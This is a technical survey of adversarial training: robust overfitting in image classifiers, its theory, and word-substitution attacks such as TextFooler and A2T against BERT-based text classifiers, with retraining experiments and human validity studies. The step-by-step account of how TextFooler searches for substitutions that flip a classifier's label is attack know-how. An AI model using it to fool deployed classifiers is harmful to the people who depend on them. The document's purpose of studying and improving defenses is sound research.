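Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 8/255, and tracked accuracy on test images attacked with ten-step PGD. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on the attacked test images was 56.8% shortly after the first reduction but had dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images had kept falling.

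The same thing happened on other datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the best checkpoint and averaged over the last five epochs.

| Data | Limit on the attack | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 per pixel value | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance of 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
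| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

For ImageNet, they continued training a published model, and its accuracy varied so much over the last epochs (a standard deviation of 8.9 points) that the size of the fall is uncertain.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score could overstate its accuracy. To check this, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest and kept the weights that did best on the held-out images. These weights correctly classified 53.1% of attacked test images, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the highest test score. Early stopping therefore works without using the test set to choose the checkpoint.

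It also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a published accuracy of 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, which researchers regarded as a clear advance on PGD training. With the same network design and attack, PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint reached 57.7%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell to 49.4%, which showed that much of the apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training.

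Standard remedies for overfitting helped less. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 scored 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Penalties on large weights gave 47.0% at best. More gradual learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and their best checkpoints were worse. Wider networks were more robust overall but also lost robustness late in training. Only adding 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier gave a clear improvement, raising accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

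### Why this doesn't contradict the convergence theorems

Write R_new(θ) for the expected robust loss on new examples. Then

$$R_{\text{new}}(\theta)=R(\theta)+\big[R_{\text{new}}(\theta)-R(\theta)\big].$$

The convergence theorems of Wang and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues cover only the robust loss on the training set, R(θ), or the version of it measured with the training attack. Late in training, this term keeps falling, but the gap in brackets grows faster than the term falls. Li and Telgarsky, whose theorem does cover new data, stop training early.

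An explanation of robust overfitting must therefore account for the gap. Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of cross-entropy in the attack. Other researchers attribute it to how wide networks fit their training data, abrupt changes in the attack as the weights change, or a shortage of data.

### Wide networks that lose the effect of the attack

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, studied adversarial training in the regime where a network is nearly linear in its weights. Let r(t) be the list of errors on the n training inputs at time t, meaning the network's outputs minus the correct values. Let Θ be the n × n matrix of neural tangent kernel values, which measure how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. With squared loss and very small steps, ordinary training follows

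$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\Theta\,r.$$

Fu and Wang replace the usual attack, which has a fixed radius, with gradient ascent for a fixed time at an adjustable rate. With squared loss, the attack pushes each output further from its correct value, and in the linearized network it multiplies the error on example i by a factor e^{a_i}. The exponent a_i is the squared length of the input gradient times the attack's rate and duration. Put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix E, and training becomes

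$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\Theta E\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(t)=e^{-\Theta E t}\,r(0)$$

if the attack's strength stays constant. An exponent of 0.7, for instance, doubles an example's error and gives it twice the weight in each update. In this model, adversarial training is ordinary training with some examples weighted more heavily.

The weights affect which examples the network fits first, but not the function it converges to. Every update adds a combination of the same n functions, one for each training input, and only one combination fits all the labels, so adversarial and ordinary training both converge to it. Fu and Wang use the term "degeneration" for this process, in which the adversarially trained network gains robustness early on and then turns into the network that ordinary training would have produced. They also state the formula for r(t) for attacks whose strength varies over time. In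 that case the formula holds only if the matrices ΘE at different times commute, but the argument about the endpoint does not need this condition.

The degeneration depends on a strong simplification. The linearized network computes errors on the altered images but weight gradients on the original ones, so it ends up fitting the original images. Fu and Wang justify this simplification in a limit where the number of input entries grows with the width. At a practical radius, the altered images have different gradients, and training fits those images instead. The real and linearized networks also match only over a fixed training time, but the degeneration occurs as time goes to infinity.

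Experiments show a much smaller effect. At the end of training, the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues still classified 48.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary network tested by Mądry and colleagues. The kernel also may not stay fixed when robust overfitting sets in, which happens after epoch 100, when the learning rate drops. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the kernel of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It barely changed from one epoch to the next between about epochs 10 and 100, but it changed significantly over training as a whole.

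Fu and Wang took the theory's formula for an infinitely wide network and used attacked validation images to adjust the total weight that each training example receives. This amounts to choosing a separate stopping time for each example. On 12,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, the three-layer version reached 23.45% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.81% for its ordinary counterpart and 26.93% for an adversarially trained finite-width network. Reweighting can thus produce much of the finite-width network's robustness, as long as training doesn't run to the end.

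### A generalization bound that more data does not shrink

Uniform stability limits the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data by comparing two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. Both runs use stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and a constant learning rate α. If the loss is smooth and convex in the weights and α is small enough, a step on the same example in both runs cannot push their weights further apart. Only the example that differs can, and it comes up once in n steps on average, where n is the number of training examples. If the slope of the loss is at most L, the gap after T steps is at most 2L²αT/n.

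Adversarial training breaks the first part of this argument. Even when the two runs have almost identical weights, the attack may choose different alterations of the same image, because the robust loss has kinks where alterations tie for worst. Two allowed alterations are at most 2ε apart. If the weight gradient changes with the input at a rate of at most L_z, the two gradients can differ by up to 2L_zε, and this can happen at every step. Xiao and colleagues obtain

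$$\text{gap}\;\le\; L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\alpha T.$$

With L = 1, L_z = 10, ε = 0.03 and n = 50,000, the first term in the brackets is 0.6 and the second is 0.00004, so doubling the data would barely change the bound. If the loss were strongly concave in the input, as Wang and colleagues assumed, the worst alteration would change smoothly with the weights and the first term would disappear.

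The bound gives a reason to stop early. More steps reduce the training error but raise the limit on the gap. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, Xiao and colleagues' combined bound is lowest at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\varepsilon+2L^2/n}}.$$

With the numbers above, T\* is about 120 times smaller than at ε = 0. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap without worsening the bound on training error. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks at a constant learning rate with ε between 2/255 and 10/255, and found that robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε, as the bound suggests.

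An upper bound permits overfitting without proving that it will happen. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, constructed a smooth, convex loss for which the two runs really do separate. With stochastic gradient descent, the expected distance between their weights is at least of order

$$\min\Big\{1,\frac Tn\Big\}\,\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{\alpha T}{n}.$$

The factor T/n appears because the runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. After n steps, roughly one pass through the data, the factor no longer matters, and the first term does not shrink as n grows. Xiao and colleagues have a similar lower bound, also proportional to ε, but it lacks this factor and so cannot hold for runs much shorter than n steps. Both results are about the distance between weights, and networks with different weights can still have the same robust loss.

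For losses that are not convex in the weights, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound that again includes a term proportional to ε and T, even with a shrinking learning rate. They assume that the loss never exceeds some maximum B, so once enough steps push the bound above B, it is no longer informative. Their smoothness assumptions also exclude ReLU networks. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that the robust loss of smooth networks is still weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic term makes it convex.

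Xing and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to the weights and inputs at each step, which makes it unlikely that training lands on a kink. They prove that this improves stability for linear regression and two kinds of linear classifier when the inputs are Gaussian. Without such a change, balancing stability and training error under their theory would take n² steps with a learning rate of 1/n^{3/2}. For 50,000 images, that is 2.5 billion steps, which they consider impractical.

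The attack's design may also matter. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* drops the usual assumptions about the robust loss and bounds the generalization gap by how much the attack magnifies small differences. It attributes robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function. Because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a change from 0.001 to −0.001 makes a step of size 2 move the pixel down by 2 instead of up by 2. But the paper finds the same weakness in many related attacks, so replacing the sign function may not be enough. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting with attacks limited by Euclidean distance, which usually rescale the gradient instead of taking signs.

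### Robust learning can need more data

Learning to classify robustly can take more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for data from two spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least on the order of √d/log d (described in Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019, *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*).

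A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the two class centers are μ and −μ, where each of the 10,000 entries of μ is 1 or −1, and every entry of an input has added noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new input, the score for the correct class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. If an attacker shifts each entry by 0.5 to lower the score, the score falls by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,000, and the classifier is almost always wrong.

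The weights w are mostly noise. On ordinary inputs, the noise in different entries tends to cancel out, but an attacker can exploit all of it at once. Averaging more training examples reduces this noise. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to √d, so does the number of examples this classifier needs.

This explains why the gap can be larger for robust loss than for ordinary loss, but not why it widens during training. In an earlier paper, which Fu and Wang summarize, Li and Li found that a two-layer convolutional network under adversarial training gradually memorizes the random noise in individual training images. This may be why the gap widens. The improvement that Rice and colleagues got from extra images is consistent with both results.

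More training data, including synthetic images, has also contributed to progress since 2020, as have larger networks and averaged weights. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalog scores about 75% under AutoAttack, while early-stopped PGD training reached 56.8% against a weaker attack. The 2024 scaling-law study, which examined model size, dataset size and synthetic image quality, predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%.

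### Minimizing the robust training loss can be the wrong method

Montasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes of classifiers, no number of examples is enough to learn robustly if the learner must choose a member of the class. This holds even for a class with a VC dimension of 1, which is easy to learn in the ordinary setting, and even when some member has no robust errors.

For any number m, they construct such a class from 3m points whose allowed sets do not overlap. Each classifier has m hidden points, one in the allowed set of each of m of the 3m points. It labels its hidden points −1 and everything else +1. No two classifiers share a hidden point. The data come from 2m of the 3m points, all with the correct label +1. One classifier has all its hidden points in the allowed sets of the other m points, so it makes no robust errors.

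A learner that sees m examples can rule out every classifier with a hidden point near one of them. Any classifier it picks from the rest must have hidden points near m of the unseen points, of which there are at least 2m. The learner cannot tell which unseen points belong to the data. On average, at least half of the classifier's hidden points are near points that belong to the data, which gives a robust error of at least m/2 out of 2m, or 25%. Montasser and colleagues conclude that for some choice of the data, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The robust loss on the training examples can still be zero.

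A learner that may output a classifier outside the class can simply take a majority vote of any three classifiers in it. No two classifiers share a hidden point, so the vote outputs +1 everywhere and makes no robust errors. Montasser and colleagues showed that some such learner succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension, though it may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension.

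Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, found a much simpler method. It draws many random resamples of the training data, minimizes the robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If some classifier in the class has no robust errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote has a robust error of at most a constant times

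$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where v is the VC dimension. Any single minimizer may have hidden errors near a new input, but different minimizers tend to have them in different places. The number of classifiers in the vote must be on the order of the dual VC dimension, a related quantity that can be as large as 2^{v+1} − 1. Montasser also proves that this cost is unavoidable in general. For some classes, a learner that runs the minimizer fewer times than the dual VC dimension has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has.

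These results rule out any general theorem that, whenever the VC dimension is finite, a low robust training loss on enough data implies robustness on new inputs. They do not show that PGD training of neural networks must fail. The constructed class excludes the constant classifier that solves the problem, but a neural network can easily represent that classifier. PGD training also only approximates the exact minimization that Montasser assumes.

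### Data on which adversarial training provably works

With stronger assumptions about the data, adversarial training can provably produce networks that are robust on new inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) considers images with two kinds of features. Robust features survive small alterations but appear in few places, while non-robust features are easy to disturb but appear in many places. A two-layer convolutional network trained in the ordinary way mainly learns the non-robust features. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones, because the alterations make non-robust features less useful for lowering the loss.

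Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight them. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In each image, one patch contains a signal, one of two perpendicular vectors of length s, depending on the class. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per entry, perpendicular to both signals. The attacker may move each patch by a Euclidean distance of at most τ, and training uses the worst alteration.

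The conditions depend on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = s/(σ√d), where d is the number of entries in a patch. With N training images, a target training loss of κ and an attention layer of width h, the theorem covers two cases, up to constants:

- **Small radius.** τ is at most s/ln h, and N·SNR² is at least 1. The attention layer learns to focus on the signal, much as in ordinary training.
- **Moderate radius.** τ is larger than this but at most proportional to s, and N·SNR² is at least 1/κ. The attack prevents attention from learning, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the network behaves like a linear model.

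In both cases, the robust training loss falls to κ. The robust error on new images is at most

$$\exp\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{s}\Big)^2\Big)=\exp\Big(-\frac{C\,(s-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

for some constant C. The network fits its training data almost perfectly and still resists attacks on new images, as long as the signal that the attacker leaves intact is strong compared with the noise.

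Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once τ reaches s, but the real threshold is lower. The two signals are √2·s apart, so an attacker who can move a patch by 0.71s can shift either one to the midpoint between them. The two classes then look identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. The constant in the moderate-radius case must therefore be less than 0.71.

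The theorem also requires very large dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, h must be at least N²/κ² even when the SNR is 1. For 50,000 images and a target loss of 0.01, this is 2.5 × 10¹³. The synthetic experiments used 2 to 22 training images and a width of 128, well outside the stated conditions, but the boundary between high and low test accuracy still roughly followed a curve of constant N·SNR². When the SNR or the number of images was too low, the network fitted its training data without becoming reliably robust. Real images have no single signal patch whose strength is measurable in advance, so developers can't use the theorem to predict whether robust overfitting will occur.

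### Is adversarial training stable?

Adversarial training is usually stable as an optimization process. The training-attack loss falls steadily in practice, although the proofs cover only special cases such as linear classifiers and extremely wide networks. The known guarantees of stability under changes to the training data are weak. The general bounds contain a term that more data does not remove, and Xing and colleagues show that for some losses the weights really are this sensitive. The method is meant to make predictions stable under changes to the input, and it does so for many images but not all. At the end of training, the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues was more stable in the optimization sense than at its best checkpoint, but it classified fewer attacked images correctly.

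## Retraining text classifiers on the output of word-substitution attacks

An attack on an image takes a few gradient steps, so adversarial training can run a new one at every update. Attacks on text are much slower because they try one word after another and query the classifier each time. Papers that introduce such attacks therefore usually test a faster defense, adversarial retraining on a fixed set of examples generated by the attack. The same attack then tends to succeed somewhat less often, but retraining does not solve the min-max problem, and in one experiment it made a classifier easier to attack.

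### How a word-substitution attack works

In most of these papers, the attacker can submit texts to the classifier and see the probability of each label, but cannot see the weights. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much this changes the classifier's output. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out very common ones such as "the" and "when".
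2. For the highest-ranked word, look up its 50 nearest neighbors among word vectors and keep those that are close enough and have the same part of speech.
3. Put each substitute into the text. Discard it if a separate language model scores the new version as too different from the current one.
4. Query the classifier with the remaining versions. If any of them changes the predicted label, return the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise, keep the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct label and move on to the next word.

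PWWS instead takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database of synonyms, while BERT-Attack and BAE use a masked language model, which predicts missing words from context. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how these sources can produce poor substitutes. In one common set of word vectors, the nearest neighbors of "expensive" include "cheaper", which is why TextFooler uses vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. A masked language model asked to complete "the food was" may propose "good" or "bad", since both are fluent.

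A text with 20 replaceable words and five options for each (the original and four substitutes) has 5²⁰ possible versions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. On movie reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler queried a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, an average of 166 times per review. Even if every query tested a different version, the attack would cover fewer than two in every trillion.

The order in which an attack tries words strongly affects its success. When Jin and colleagues attacked words in ranked order, BERT classified only 11.5% of the attacked reviews correctly, compared with 68.3% when they changed the same share of words but chose them at random. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found, however, that when the limits on substitutes are loose, even simple rules that pick nearest neighbors without querying the classifier almost always succeed.

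### Two retraining experiments

*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) introduced an attack that randomly proposes how many words to change, which words, and what to replace them with. The attack accepts or rejects each proposal according to how well the changed text fools the classifier and how similar it remains to the original. A second procedure then restores original words where doing so doesn't make the attack fail.

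For the retraining experiment, they attacked training articles from AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, and added different amounts of the output to the training data, from 0% to 40%. They then ran the attack again on the retrained classifiers. Its success rate fell by more than 10% for a BERT classifier and more than 5% for TextCNN, a small convolutional network. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose until the adversarial share reached roughly 30%, then declined. (The paper's text describes the data as AG News, but the caption to the accuracy results names SST2, a set of sentences from movie reviews.)

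Ni and colleagues conclude that retraining "greatly improved" robustness. But in their main experiments, the attack fooled TextCNN on 93.8% of AG News texts, and a 5% reduction would lower that rate to about 89%.

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes an attack that can insert and delete words as well as substitute them. The researchers added between 1,000 and 6,000 adversarial examples made from SST2 training sentences to TextCNN's training data, and compared this with adding the same number of examples from other attacks. Their main measure was accuracy on unaltered test sentences, which was highest with examples from their own attack. This result supports using the examples to improve ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on unaltered text does not measure robustness.

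They also attacked the retrained TextCNN models with FAGA, a genetic algorithm that had not generated any of the training examples. This is a better test than the one in the 2024 paper, which used the same attack for training and testing. The FAGA test can show which attack's output protects best against FAGA, but not how the classifiers would do against other attacks.

Both papers ran the attack again on the retrained classifier, which can show that this attack has become less successful on this dataset. Showing that the attack's search for weaknesses was responsible would also require retraining on an equal number of texts with randomly chosen synonyms, and neither paper reports this comparison. The improvement can also be small in absolute terms. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, its accuracy on attacked movie reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

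### Why a fixed batch does not solve the min-max problem

Let θ₀ be the weights of the original classifier and A(θ₀, x) the text that the attack finds for it. Retraining on n original texts and b adversarial ones minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n+b}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{b}L\big(\theta,A(\theta_0,x_j),y_j\big)\Big].$$

The altered texts depend on the old weights θ₀ and stay fixed as θ changes, whereas the robust loss uses the worst text for each θ. Retraining can therefore bring the whole expression close to zero while the robust loss stays high.

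For example, suppose a classifier adds up a score for every word and calls a review negative if the total is below zero. In the review "the plot is boring", the first three words contribute 1 and "boring" contributes −3, so the total is −2 and the classifier correctly calls the review negative. The attack may replace "boring" with "dull", which scores −0.5, or "tedious", which scores −0.8. The totals become 0.5 and 0.2, so both substitutes cause an error, and the attack returns "dull" because it has the higher loss. If retraining lowers the score of "dull" to −3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the classifier gets both the original and the adversarial review right, but it still misclassifies the version with "tedious". A new attack on the updated classifier would find "tedious" immediately.

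A neural network may do better than this, because it shares much of its computation between words with similar embeddings, so training on one word can change its response to another. Experiments are needed to measure how far this protection extends. The linear game of Balcan and colleagues is a reason for caution, because training to the optimum on each fixed set of attacked inputs in that game produced a classifier with no robustness.

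TextFooler also isn't designed to maximize the loss. It stops once the label changes and returns the successful version most similar to the original. The classifier may misclassify that version by only a small margin, even though other allowed versions would cause much higher losses. This is sensible for an inconspicuous attack, but it approximates the inner maximization poorly.

### Why FOSC does not carry over to word lists

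Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem measures an attack's remaining error by its FOSC, the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts for any allowed move. One could calculate a similar number for a finite list of substitutes by applying the gradient to the differences between their embeddings, but it would not show how close the attack is to finished.

Suppose only one word can be replaced, and it has only one substitute. Let t = 0 at the original word's embedding and t = 1 at the substitute's, and let the loss along the line between them be t² − 0.5t plus a constant. The slope at the original word is −0.5, so the gradient predicts that the substitution will lower the loss by 0.5. The largest predicted rise is therefore zero, from keeping the original word, and the attack appears to be complete. But the substitution actually raises the loss by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An attack on an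 image can take smaller steps to make the gradient's prediction more accurate, but a word substitution has to cover the full distance between the two embeddings.

The theorem also relies on strong concavity to rule out ties for the worst alteration. If two alterations were tied, the point halfway between them would have a higher loss, so neither would be the worst. For text, the halfway point between two words is not an allowed input, so ties remain possible. As the weights change, the worst text can jump from one candidate to another, and the robust loss has a kink at each jump.

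For text, one can instead check whether any single substitution raises the loss further. With 20 words and four alternatives for each, this takes 80 queries. Checking every pair of substitutions takes another 3,040. Neither check rules out a worse text that differs in three or more words, and the theorem of Wang and colleagues provides no way to turn such a check into a bound on the gradient error.

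### A2T: attacking again in every epoch

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T (Attacking to Training), a method that makes attacks on text fast enough to repeat during training. A2T first trains the classifier for one epoch on ordinary data. Before each of the next three epochs, it shuffles the data and attacks the current classifier until it has 20% as many adversarial examples as there are training examples. It then trains on the original and adversarial texts, weighting the two losses equally.

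A2T reduces computation mostly through two changes to TextFooler. It ranks all the words at once by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each word's embedding, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting one at a time. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller language model that needs a tenth of the memory. Attacking 1,000 reviews from IMDB, a movie-review dataset, took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. At those speeds, attacking all 20,000 IMDB training reviews once would take about 33 hours with A2T and 96 with TextFooler. During training, A2T also makes at most 200 queries per text.

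A2T is closer to the min-max procedure than retraining on a fixed batch is, because each new set of examples targets more recent weights. Within an epoch, though, the weights change many times while the adversarial texts stay the same.

Yoo and Qi tested the method with BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, on IMDB, the shorter movie reviews of the MR dataset, Yelp reviews, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the success rates of attacks on BERT after ordinary training and after A2T. A2T training used only the first of these attacks.

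| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

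Training greatly reduced the success of A2T's own attack. On IMDB, it also made all four unseen attacks less successful. On MR and SNLI, most of the unseen attacks succeeded nearly as often as before, and TextFooler succeeded slightly more often on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on unaltered text rose on three datasets and fell on SNLI, by at most about half a point.

The low success rates in the first row partly reflect strict limits on the A2T attack, which can change at most 10% of the words, or two words in a 20-word review. With 20 proposed substitutes for each word, such a review has at most 20 × 20 + 190 × 20² = 76,400 altered versions before the similarity checks remove any. A researcher could test all of them to find the exact robust accuracy for short reviews under this threat model. TextFooler can change more words, so resistance to A2T's attack does not imply resistance to TextFooler.

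Yoo and Qi also show how misleading a fixed set of adversarial examples can be as a test. The A2T-trained classifier correctly labeled 93.96% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary BERT classifier. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained classifier directly, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

They also found that classifiers trained with different amounts of adversarial data were about equally robust, so they recommend using a small share to save time. Paraphrasing without any attack gave part of the benefit. Adding texts translated into German and back reduced the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%.

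### Fixed batches, fresh attacks and random synonyms

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared retraining on a fixed batch of adversarial examples with generating new ones during training. For the fixed batch, they ran TextFooler on the whole training set, which produced 103,026 adversarial texts for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp. To generate examples during training, they used a faster method by Meng and others.

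They added a third procedure that, for each batch, uses the gradient to select up to 40% of the words, replaces them with random neighbors from the word vectors, and adds the altered texts to the originals. It does not search for errors. It favors less similar neighbors because the attacks tend to use them. The table shows the total training time and TextFooler's success rate against the resulting BERT classifier.

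| Training | AG News, time | AG News, attack success | Yelp, time | Yelp, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19 min | 84.99% | 32 min | 90.47% |
| Fixed batch from TextFooler | 45 h 14 min | 56.20% | 56 h 53 min | 95.12% |
| Fresh attacks during training | 160 h 15 min | 34.54% | 107 h 56 min | 59.52% |
| Random substitutes | 5 h 33 min | 52.37% | 9 h 8 min | 29.79% |

On Yelp, retraining on the fixed batch made TextFooler more successful, even though TextFooler had generated the batch. Hauser and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the examples were too weak to teach the classifier much. On Yelp, 26% of the adversarial texts differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. This is consistent with TextFooler stopping as soon as an attack succeeds.

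Fresh attacks beat the fixed batch on both datasets, as expected from the min-max objective. But random substitutes did slightly better than the fixed batch on AG News, in about an eighth of the time, and had the best result on Yelp. (Hauser and colleagues stopped the fresh-attack run on Yelp before it converged, so its gap to random substitutes might have narrowed.) Much of the benefit that attack papers attribute to adversarial examples may therefore come from showing the classifier more synonyms.

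Word frequencies also indicate that TextFooler often succeeds by using words the classifier has rarely seen. In AG News, the words it replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, and their replacements had a median of 18. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. Training on random substitutes makes these rare words more familiar to the classifier.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

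Retraining gives every adversarial text the label of the original, which makes sense only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Ni and colleagues give an example from a dataset about emotions in which the BAE attack replaces "wonderful" in "made a wonderful new friend" with "nasty", and they count the attack as successful. A classifier that stops labeling the sentence as joy is arguably correct, and retraining it on the altered sentence as an example of joy would teach it a mistake.

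Hauser and colleagues tried to measure how often word substitutions preserve meaning. They took 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed crowd workers the changed word with a few words of context. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

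| Attack | Average rating | Valid substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an adversarial text as valid only if every substitution is. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) the probability that an attack changes i words, their estimate is

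$$P(\text{valid text})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With q = 0.24, a text with two changes has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one with five changes has a 0.08% chance. Averaging over the actual numbers of changes gives an estimated valid share of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

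The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. The estimate could also be too low if valid substitutions cluster in the same texts. For example, if 48% of substitutions were valid in half the texts and none were valid in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two changes would be valid instead of 5.8%. The general finding doesn't depend on assuming independence, since most individual substitutions were invalid.

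The earlier study by Jin and colleagues had a much more favorable result. Judges who compared whole sentences gave TextFooler's movie reviews an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hauser and colleagues think that readers of long texts miss small differences, so they highlighted the changed word. The wording of their instructions also mattered, since many workers in their first trial agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning until the instructions explained that fitting the context was not enough. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also examines whether these attacks preserve meaning, and cites their paper.

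The two studies also measured different things. An altered text is suitable for training if its correct label stays the same, which can happen even when its meaning changes. A review that calls a film "slow" instead of "boring" says something different but may still be negative. On SNLI, people gave Jin and colleagues' original and altered texts the same label 85% of the time, not far below the 92% for movie reviews. The 96% to 99% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many adversarial texts have the wrong label.

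A high automatic similarity score does not guarantee that a substitution preserves meaning. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, yet its substitutions had the lowest human ratings. Fraud's Bargain Attack, published two years later, accepts texts that score above 0.5 with the same sentence encoder. Yoo and Qi set stricter limits and compared A2T with a version that takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Training on that version's examples lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI, and raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of these examples no longer had the same meaning as the original text.

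### What attack success rates measure

If only 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, its 85% success rate on AG News means that it found valid adversarial examples for about 3.4% of the texts. The classifier is not necessarily robust on the other 96.6%, because TextFooler stops at its first success, valid or not, and a search restricted to valid substitutions might have found more. The published success rate can therefore overstate the classifier's vulnerability by counting invalid examples, or understate it by missing valid ones.

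Hauser and colleagues show that TextFooler's success rate depends strongly on its similarity limits. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, so a text can drift away from the original in small steps. When they required the same similarity to the original text instead, the success rate against the same classifiers fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Stricter limits on both word and sentence similarity reduced it further, to 7.51% on AG News and 11.09% on Yelp.

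Berger and colleagues argue the opposite, that the limits in a standard set of benchmarks are too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Tighter limits make the altered texts more plausible but give the search fewer alterations to choose from. Without an agreed set of allowed alterations, robustness figures from different papers are hard to compare, and a drop in one attack's success rate is weak evidence about the robust loss.

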